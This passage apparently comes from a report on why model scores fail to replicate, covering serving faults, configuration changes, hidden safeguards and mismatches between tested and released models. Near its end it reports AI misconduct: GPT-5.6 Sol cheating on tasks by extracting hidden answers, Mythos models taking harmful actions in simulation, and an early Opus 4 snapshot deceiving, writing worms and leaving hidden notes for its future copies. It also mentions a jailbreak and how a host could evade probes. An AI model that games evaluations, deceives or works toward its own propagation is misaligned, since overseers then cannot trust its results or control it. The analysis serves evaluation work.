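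Short faults are easy to miss too. A three-hour fault affects only 3 of the 24 hourly responses in a day's average, which reduces the measured change to an eighth of its size. A monitor that runs once a day may miss the fault entirely. A monitor also receives only what the host serves to its own account and region, so it won't detect a new version that the host is testing on other customers.

A fixed probe such as "x" can't reveal a change that affects only certain subjects, which matters most for tests of refusals. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moral dilemmas under its fixed name. Two of the dilemmas, both about a vet, began to trigger refusals between one round of data collection and the next. In late July 2026, two configurations of the model each refused at least 471 of 480 questions about these dilemmas. A third configuration, with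 a set budget for reasoning, refused none of its 480 during the same few days. The reply to "x" could have stayed the same throughout, so someone monitoring a claim about refusals needs to include prompts close to the ones the claim is about.

Testers can detect temporary changes in a model by asking it simple questions every day and saving the answers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports about a month of daily tests of Claude Sonnet 5, which included asking for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The model usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered the end of August. Models often get this date wrong, so the different answer alone would be weak evidence of a change. But on the same six days, its comments were also about 16% longer and it gave political reforms lower scores.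 A permutation test over all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29 gave p-values below 0.001 for both differences. This is good evidence that a different model or configuration was answering under the same name. The usual answers had returned by the end of the month, so testing only at the start and end of September would have missed the change.

None of these methods identifies the cause of a change, because new weights, a new GPU or a new system prompt can each shift the same logprobs or break the same ties. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend using cheap monitoring as an alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. A checker can do this for a single evaluation by running the probes just before and after it. If the probes show a change, the checker can repeat the evaluation before disputing the developer's figure.

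A host that wanted to hide a change could recognise the letter "x" and return saved logprobs for it. Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to the host's reputation if someone found out would outweigh the benefit. As a more direct defence, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some probes so that other people can repeat the check, while keeping the rest secret and replacing those from time to time. If only the secret probes show a change, the host may have tuned its service to pass the public test.

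## Claude's serving faults of 2025 and 2026: unchanged models, changed answers

In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same frozen file of weights and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," Clinton wrote, in a comment that Willison (2024) reposted. In August and September 2025, drift occurred in three places at once, all in the software and servers that run the weights.

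### Three faults in one month

Anthropic explained the faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* on September 17, 2025. The postmortem gave the share of requests affected only for the first fault.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; first fix September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
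| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25 to 28 | Not published |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
| Compiler error | Haiku 3.5 | August 25 or 26 to September 4 | Not published |
| Compiler error | Probably some of Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Until September 12 for Opus 3 | Not published |

The first fault was in the router. Anthropic was preparing servers that could take in a million tokens at once, and some shorter requests went to them by mistake and got worse answers. Anthropic didn't explain why those servers handled short requests badly. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more short requests to them, and the worst hour was on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

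The risk of misrouting depended heavily on the host. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A test of Sonnet 4 through Bedrock could therefore have produced a normal score while the same test through Anthropic's own API produced a lower one, even if both hosts had identical weights.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPUs (AI chips designed by Google). A speed optimization sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, according to Anthropic's first notice, which Willison (2025) quoted.

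The third fault affected how the software chose each token. Claude normally draws only from the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 99%. Finding them quickly is difficult because the model is spread over dozens of chips, so Anthropic used an approximate method. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, an error in the TPU compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) made this method return completely wrong results, which could leave out the most likely token.

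Suppose the model correctly gives "Paris" a 97% probability of being the next word, "Lyon" 2% and "Nice" 1%. If "Paris" then drops out, the software will give a wrong answer, because it has to choose between "Lyon", which now has a 67% chance, and "Nice".

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature 0. It blamed a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, which caused different parts of the software to identify different tokens as the most likely, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been masking the compiler error. Whether the error appeared then depended on unrelated details, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

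Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, at a small loss of efficiency. It warned that the new method might treat tokens near the threshold slightly differently, so the repaired service wasn't configured quite as before. Anthropic's promise to keep a named model fixed doesn't cover this kind of change.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries the change on a small group of users. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It may correct one wrong word in a long piece of reasoning and still reach the right answer, which is all that most benchmarks score. The evaluations were also noisy. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong (Willison, 2025).

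Users' reports didn't point to one cause either, because the symptoms varied by model and platform and many people noticed nothing. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. One user could have a whole conversation with a faulty configuration while a colleague using the same model name had no trouble. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

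Anthropic began marking faults as resolved before it had finished all the repairs. On September 9, its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added that one of the two had also affected Opus 3. The routing fix reached Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI only by September 16, and Bedrock by September 18. A tester who restarted a test on September 9 because of that notice could still have encountered a fault.

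Anthropic has since built evaluations that better distinguish a working installation from a broken one, and it promised to run quality checks continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters. In a Hacker News comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn found it odd that the plan relied so much on evaluations and didn't mention unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time. His criticism is fair for the third fault, because a direct test of the token-selection routine wouldn't depend on whether Claude recovers from its mistakes.

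### How an intermittent fault changes a score

Suppose a model has accuracy $a$ on normal requests, and a fault lowers it by $d$ on a fraction $f$ of requests. The average score is then

$$(1-f)\,a+f\,(a-d)=a-fd$$

so the score falls by $f$ times $d$. Anthropic didn't publish $d$ for any of the faults. If normal accuracy were 80% and misrouted requests scored 60%, $d$ would be 20 points, and a checker would need runs of roughly these sizes:

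| Share of requests hit | Fall in the average score | Questions needed in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (early August) | 0.16 points | 980,000 |
| 16% (worst hour) | 3.2 points | 2,600 |
| 100% | 20 points | 80 |

The last column gives the size at which a comparison of one normal run with one faulty run has an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes each run uses its own random questions. Using the same questions in both runs removes some of the noise and lowers the sizes in the column.

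A re-run of 200 questions would have detected the fault only about 12% of the time, even in the worst hour. In early August, almost no re-run would have detected it. Monitoring that sends only a few requests has the same weakness. When the fault hit 0.8% of requests, a probe of 15 requests, the number used in the border-input method, had an 89% chance of never reaching the wrong servers.

The formula can also help rule out a fault. If a developer reports a refusal rate of 95% and a checker gets 85%, a fault that affects 16% of requests explains the gap only if it lowers the refusal rate on those requests by more than 60 percentage points. A different grading method would be a more likely explanation.

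Both calculations assume that each request has an independent chance of hitting the fault, but sticky routing breaks this assumption. In the extreme case, where every request in a run goes to the same kind of server, 16% of runs would lose the full 20 points and the rest would lose nothing. The average loss across all checkers would still be 3.2 points.

Agents are more exposed to serving faults than models that answer single questions, because one task can take a hundred requests. If 0.8% of requests fail independently, 55% of such tasks will include at least one failure. The same arithmetic applies to deliberate changes to some requests, such as the hidden safeguards of Claude Fable 5. A checker can guard against serving faults by spreading a test over several days and saving the time of every request, since a fault will then tend to appear as a cluster of bad results.

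### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Claude Code users began complaining again in March 2026. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, but much shorter waits. Anthropic announced the change inside the program and let users switch back, though most kept the default. It made high effort the default again on April 7.

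A caching fault followed on March 26. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. After an hour without activity, the server's cached copy of the conversation expires and the next request costs more. To reduce that cost, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, the program deleted it on every later turn and kept only the latest piece. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the fault on April 10.

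These two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The third, on April 16, also affected the new Opus 4.7. Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. It withdrew the instruction on April 20. The 3% is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give its size, and the largest drop among several evaluations can be partly due to chance.

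The caching fault appeared only after an hour's pause, so a benchmark of any size that sent its requests without a break would have had $f = 0$ and missed it. Code reviews and automated tests did not catch it either, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Staff had often been using builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one. Anthropic now wants more of them to use the public build, and it promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt.

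Anthropic said that the API and the inference layer (the systems that run the model) were unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the weights were unaffected too. Anthropic's post doesn't mention weights, but InfoQ's claim fits its explanation, since all three changes altered what Claude Code sent to the model. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 directly through the API, with their own prompt and effort setting, would not have been affected by any of the changes. Someone who tested "Opus 4.6 in Claude Code" in February and again in late March would have compared two configurations.

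Such a test may measure more than one model. Users quoted by InfoQ say that Claude Code sends some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that only detailed logs show this.

Changing a system prompt can do far more damage than a 3% loss. In May 2025, after an unauthorized change to its prompt, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts on X. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI said the underlying language model wasn't the cause and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that included old instructions telling the bot not to worry about offending people. Tests of Grok through xAI's API would probably have shown neither problem. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can follow the changes it discloses.

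### The suspicion of cost-cutting

Many users believed that Anthropic was making Claude worse on purpose to save money. Anthropic denied this, writing in 2025 that it never lowers quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models.

The 2025 faults fit the denial well. Putting Thai characters into English answers saves nothing, and the final repair made the service slightly less efficient. However, trying to improve efficiency contributed to two of the three faults. In its August notice, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic said it often makes changes to improve efficiency.

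The suspicion has more support in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, describes Anthropic as short of computing power, with outages and tighter usage limits at busy hours. Anthropic admitted that demand had stretched its infrastructure. An OpenAI executive also claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity, but a competitor has an obvious interest in saying so. All three changes to Claude Code were meant to reduce waiting or the number of tokens, which also saves computing power. Anthropic knowingly and openly accepted slightly worse answers when it changed the effort setting, and says it did so because of long waits and users' limits. The other two losses appear to have been mistakes, and the caching fault used up customers' limits faster.

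Outsiders could confirm that something had changed. Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev identifies as a senior director of AI at AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading files first to editing them first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Less effort and deleted reasoning could well produce this pattern, but outsiders can't tell from session files why Anthropic made a change.

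Other figures are weaker evidence of a decline. Nolan reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec told Forbes his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but this figure combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, barely more than the 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

Independent trackers offer better evidence because they repeat the same kind of test. Early in 2026, before any of the three changes, *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* (qwesr123) reported a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month on SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of real programming tasks. The tracker ran 50 tasks a day, so a single day's score could easily be off by 7 points, and only longer averages could reveal a 4% drop. Because it tested Claude Code as a whole, its results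 couldn't separate a change in the model from a change in the product.

Outsiders can directly test one part of Anthropic's denial. If the company lowered quality when its servers were busy, scores on a fixed set of questions sent through the API should drop at peak hours. For a model with 80% accuracy, detecting a drop of 2 percentage points would take about 6,500 answers from busy hours and as many from quiet ones.

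## Claude Fable 5: one set of weights, two names and hidden safeguards

The serving faults changed Claude's answers by accident, but in June 2026 Anthropic deliberately released one set of weights under two names, each configured to behave differently. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the testing and safety of both, describes them as two configurations of one model. For its first few days, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that weakened some answers with no notice to the user.

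### What Fable 5 adds to the weights

Fable 5 has safety classifiers that Mythos 5 lacks. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier falls back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, and in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5.

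The published scores, in percent, fit that description. Those for Fable 5 include any fallbacks:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

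On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. If those trials had succeeded at Opus 4.8's overall rate and the rest at Mythos 5's, the score would have been about 86.9% (0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7). Fable 5 scored 2.6 points lower. With a few hundred trials, that gap may well be due to chance, but the classifiers could also have been triggered more often by harder tasks, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over partway through. A checker therefore can't reliably predict Fable 5's score from the other two models' scores.

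The classifiers fire far more often in tests of hacking ability. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of the test's 16 milestones, and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. Anthropic didn't publish a score for Fable 5, reasoning that it would perform almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. This is a reasonable inference from how often the classifiers fired, but it isn't a measurement of the combined system.

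A similar problem affects safety tests. Anthropic's main alignment assessment tested Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards. In a smaller set of about 440 investigations, an AI investigator tried to get Fable 5, with its safeguards on, to help with misuse. Fable 5 appeared harder to misuse than Opus 4.8, but over half of the transcripts included a fallback, so the result partly reflects the classifiers and Opus 4.8 and is weaker evidence about the new weights.

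A matching weight hash would show that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but not that they behave the same. A checker couldn't tell from the hash whether a request to attack Chrome would get an answer from those weights, from Opus 4.8 or no answer.

The names don't fully identify the configurations either. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. In its announcement, Anthropic calls this version Fable 5 with safeguards removed in one place and Mythos 5 in another. Anthropic also mixed up the names in the system card, and two days after publication it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

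### A safeguard that users couldn't see

The original system card described a fourth safeguard, for requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the full passage. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

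According to the passage, Anthropic might weaken an answer through methods such as changing the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction), or lightweight fine-tuning such as LoRA. The first two don't change the weight files, and a hash of the original files wouldn't cover weights added by LoRA.

Few customers would have found this passage on their own. The launch announcement listed only the other three areas and promised that users would be informed of every fallback. The hidden safeguard was consistent with that promise because it didn't hand the request to another model, but readers of the announcement would have had no reason to suspect that the safeguard existed.

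Criticism began within hours of the release on June 9. On June 10, Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, drew attention to the passage and objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". By June 11, Anthropic had apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic revised the system card the same day.

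On June 12, Anthropic suspended access to both models to comply with US export controls. It restored access on July 1, according to a notice that Willison (2026) quoted. The hidden safeguard was therefore probably in public use for no more than three days. Still, someone who tested `claude-fable-5` on June 10 and again on July 2 could have tested two different configurations, even if the weights hadn't changed.

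The revised card mentions an earlier safeguard that modified the model's capabilities at runtime, but it no longer includes the 0.03% estimate or the three example methods. Anyone who relies on a system card should therefore save a dated copy, as they would with a model's outputs.

### Why Anthropic hid it, and what critics objected to

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, quotes at length a statement from Anthropic explaining why it hid the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with "very few false positives". It warned that making the safeguard visible would cause more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

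A narrow safeguard interferes with fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic did disclose the policy, though in a place where few people would look. But outsiders couldn't check the claim about false positives, and users couldn't report a mistaken intervention because they wouldn't know it had happened. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve earlier classifiers, and that it could widen the safeguard without outsiders being able to tell. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* objects that the 0.03% estimate measures only how often the safeguard fires.

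The hidden safeguard also affected people whose requests never triggered it, because researchers working near its boundary couldn't tell whether it had caused a poor answer. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that making people worry about 3% of requests does more harm than visibly downgrading 0.3% of them. These percentages are illustrative, but the argument is sound because users have to decide whether to trust each answer without knowing if the safeguard was active.

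Some critics objected to the restriction itself. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the restriction had more to do with protecting Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. The switch to a visible fallback let users see when the restriction applied, but it didn't settle that dispute.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. The answer was good enough that the commenter might not have known about the switch without the notice.

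The visible safeguard seems to have become more accurate since then. As of September 2026, *Refusals and fallback* in Anthropic's API documentation lists frontier AI development among the categories with "low volumes of false positives". If Anthropic's measurements are right, it could have had a visible safeguard with few false positives by waiting a few months.

### When 0.03% of traffic is most of a test

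A safeguard that acts on 0.03% of all requests can still act on most of the requests in one evaluation. Suppose 400 of every million requests are about developing frontier models, and the safeguard acts on 300 of those. It then acts on 0.03% of all requests but 75% of the requests in an evaluation made up of such requests.

| | 200 ordinary requests | 200 requests about frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|
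| Expected number affected | 0.06 | 150 |
| Chance that none is affected | 94% | practically zero |
| Fall in the average score, if each affected answer loses 20 points | 0.006 points | 15 points |

The 400 requests and the 20 points are assumptions, since Anthropic published neither figure, but its estimate for organisations supports the same conclusion. If the affected 0.1% of organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have acted on about 30% of their requests. They may well have been heavier users, which would lower that share, but someone testing AI research ability would probably have been in this group.

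This kind of concentration occurred with the cybersecurity classifiers. They flagged 99% of the attempts on ExploitBench, while all of the launch classifiers together caused fallbacks in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions.

This matters when repeating one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, in which the model has to make a small language model train faster. Mythos 5 achieved an average speedup of about 70 times, and Opus 4.8 about 33 times. Suppose a checker had repeated the test with Fable 5 on June 10 and measured a speedup of 45 times. The hidden safeguard might have weakened the answers, although Anthropic hasn't published whether this task would have triggered it. Anthropic's figure might also have been wrong, or the checker's test machine might have been different. A different machine is a realistic explanation because Anthropic discovered that it had been running this test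 on whichever type of processor was available. When it repeated the test on a fixed type, the result for Opus 4.7 rose from about 35 to 51.

The API response wouldn't have revealed the safeguard. No other model had taken over, so a response that named `claude-fable-5` would have been accurate. Monitoring with fixed probes wouldn't have revealed the safeguard either, because it was there from the first day and didn't act on ordinary prompts. Sending the same requests to Mythos 5 without the safeguard would have given the clearest evidence, but few people had access to it.

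### Recording a visible fallback

A visible fallback solves this problem only if the test software records it. When a request is flagged, Anthropic's apps switch to another model automatically, but its API returns a refusal unless the tester has turned on fallback. The API returns this refusal as a normal response, not an error, so a script can easily count it as a wrong answer.

If fallback had been off and the same 20.9% of Terminal-Bench trials had ended in refusals and scored zero, Fable 5 couldn't have scored above 79.1%, even by solving everything else. At Mythos 5's average success rate on the remaining trials, it would have scored about 70%. A developer using fallback could therefore publish 84%, while a checker without it could get about 70% with the same weights, classifiers and tasks.

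*Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute's testing software, Inspect, handles refusals and fallbacks. By default, Inspect scores a task that ends in a refusal like any other, so the task usually gets a zero that looks like a real failure. A checker can make Inspect report an error instead. If fallback is on, Inspect records which model produced each response and counts the fallbacks in each task. Inspect supports fallback only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure, it ignores the setting and shows a warning, so the same test script can give different scores on different hosts.

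After a fallback, Anthropic's API may send later messages in the conversation straight to the second model, Opus 4.8, for about an hour. These responses don't contain the marker that normally shows a switch, so a checker who counts only markers will attribute some of Opus 4.8's responses to Fable 5. The checker needs to save the model name and usage record from every response.

One answer can come from two models. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through an answer that the API is sending piece by piece (streaming), the second model continues from the text already written. Without streaming, the API discards the partial text and the second model starts again, so the choice to stream can change the answer that a checker grades.

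The checker should also name a particular second model in the request. By default, Anthropic chooses one according to the type of request and can change its choice later.

A block by a classifier and a refusal by the model itself return the same stop reason, so tests of refusals also need Anthropic's separate category field, which names the classifier responsible. A developer who counts every block as a refusal and a checker who counts only the refusals the user finally receives can get different refusal rates from identical responses.

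For others to be able to check a published score, the developer therefore has to state which configuration it tested, which safeguards were on and on what date, and what happened to blocked requests. The checker can then use the same settings and report the share of tasks with a fallback or refusal next to the overall score. A separate score for the remaining tasks is also useful, but it doesn't estimate the underlying model's overall ability, because the classifiers don't remove tasks at random. These details also matter for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic again released as two configurations of one model.

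Only the developer has a record of which requests a hidden safeguard affected. Even if the developer believes it can't tell ordinary users when the safeguard acts, it could give an approved checker a list of the affected requests after the test. Without that list, the checker can report Fable 5's answers but can't tell how much of a low score is due to the safeguard.

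## When the tested model is not the released model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same weights, but some developers have publicised test results for one model and then released a different one under the same or nearly the same name. Outsiders caught two such cases in April 2025, involving Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's o3, because both models had public scores that they could try to reproduce. Similar mismatches are common in safety testing before release, where outsiders can rarely repeat the tests.

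### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks models by votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. When Meta released Llama 4, a model named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second. The Maverick weights Meta published were different, and they ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested them, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

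Meta acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version" in LMArena's ranking. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to optimise for human preference (statement reposted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests behind the ranking. The experimental model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. But it fell only to fifth place when LMArena corrected for length and formatting, so voters probably also liked other things about it.

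The drop of 30 places overstates the difference in quality, because many models on the list had nearly equal scores. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said users were getting uneven results because some hosts hadn't yet got the new model running properly. Hosts often have such trouble in a model's first week, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Meta had entered a different model from the one it released. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported.

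LMSYS (2024), the group behind LMArena, had published a policy a year earlier that came close to covering this case by limiting the ranking to models that third parties could use. Arena's stricter current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score before its model is public to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the released model. The policy doesn't explain how Arena would discover a difference, so Arena seems to rely mainly on the developer's word.

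Arena has another rule that gives better protection. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. This also helps when developers test several variants in private and release the highest-scoring one, because new votes on the released model aren't biased by that selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Even if 27 variants were equally good, the highest measured score would be about two standard errors above their true level by luck.

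### Two models called o3

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed a model called o3, and ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, announced its scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gave 75.7% for a low-compute setting and 87.5% for one that used 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize added a notice to its original post, began calling the first model "o3-preview", and tested the new one on the same set of hidden puzzles:

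| Model and setting | Score |
|---|---|
| o3-preview, low compute | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, high compute | 87.5% |
| Released o3, low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released o3, medium reasoning effort | 53% |

The comparison was imperfect because "low" meant different things for the two models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists several differences between them. OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but didn't train the released model on it directly. The released model could also read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also offered less computing per question than the preview had used. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the preview with the released model's computing budget, so outsiders can't tell from the scores how much of the drop came from the weights and how much from the budget.

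Missing answers explain little of the score difference. At medium effort, the released o3 returned answers to 93 of 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%. At high effort, it answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize kept that figure off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles.

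### What safety evaluators receive

Outside safety evaluators usually start before a model is finished. The developer gives them a snapshot, which it often calls a checkpoint, some days or weeks before launch. The version varies a good deal:

| Model | Evaluator | Version received | Evidence about the released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | METR, Apollo Research and others | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates | Access to the launch candidates |
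| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo | Early snapshot | Anthropic's tests of similar scenarios |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Early snapshot | Anthropic's own comparison |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two checkpoints, with the API's biology filter off | Benchmark scores for the later checkpoint |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Direct tests |
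| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | SecureBio | Several checkpoints | Results for the "representative launch candidate" |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | "Near-final, representative version" | OpenAI's description of the version as representative |

The o3 entry comes from OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In a separate document, the institute (2025) describes how outside groups sent Anthropic summaries of their findings on Sonnet 4.5 so that Anthropic could reproduce them and compare the snapshots with the final version. This is better than no comparison, but Anthropic carried it out itself.

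METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. It received the final checkpoint, the model's unedited reasoning, and a version that, judging by the name "railfree", lacked some of the usual safeguards. It still couldn't produce a firm result. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes such tasks half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A developer and a checker could therefore test identical weights and publish figures that differ by a factor of more than twenty because they scored cheating differently.

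Calling a checkpoint "representative" is a weaker claim than calling it "final". The biosecurity group SecureBio relied on being told that its checkpoint was the representative launch candidate, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also calls the version Apollo tested "representative" and doesn't explain how it differed from the final one. The card doesn't identify the version that AISI used for its alignment tests.

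The safeguards in place also differ from test to test. OpenAI runs many of its own safety tests on the model without the classifiers and other protections around it. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models on this test refuse over 90% by combining training with outside filters. In its tests of GPT-5.5, SecureBio instead measured what the model knew about virology, with the biology filter off because it would have hidden some of that knowledge.

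With GPT-5.5, the uncertainty was about the safeguards that OpenAI launched. In six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak, which worked across many different requests for help with hacking. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. The repaired safeguards may have worked well, but AISI's published finding was about the unrepaired ones, and the assurance about the repair came from OpenAI.

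Sometimes an evaluator tests one model but doesn't get access to its successor before release. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In a simulation Anthropic ran, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation doesn't predict real-world behaviour, but a gap that large is a good reason not to apply AISI's results for Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1.

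### An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or inside the company. The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some tests it tried to write self-propagating worms, and it fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

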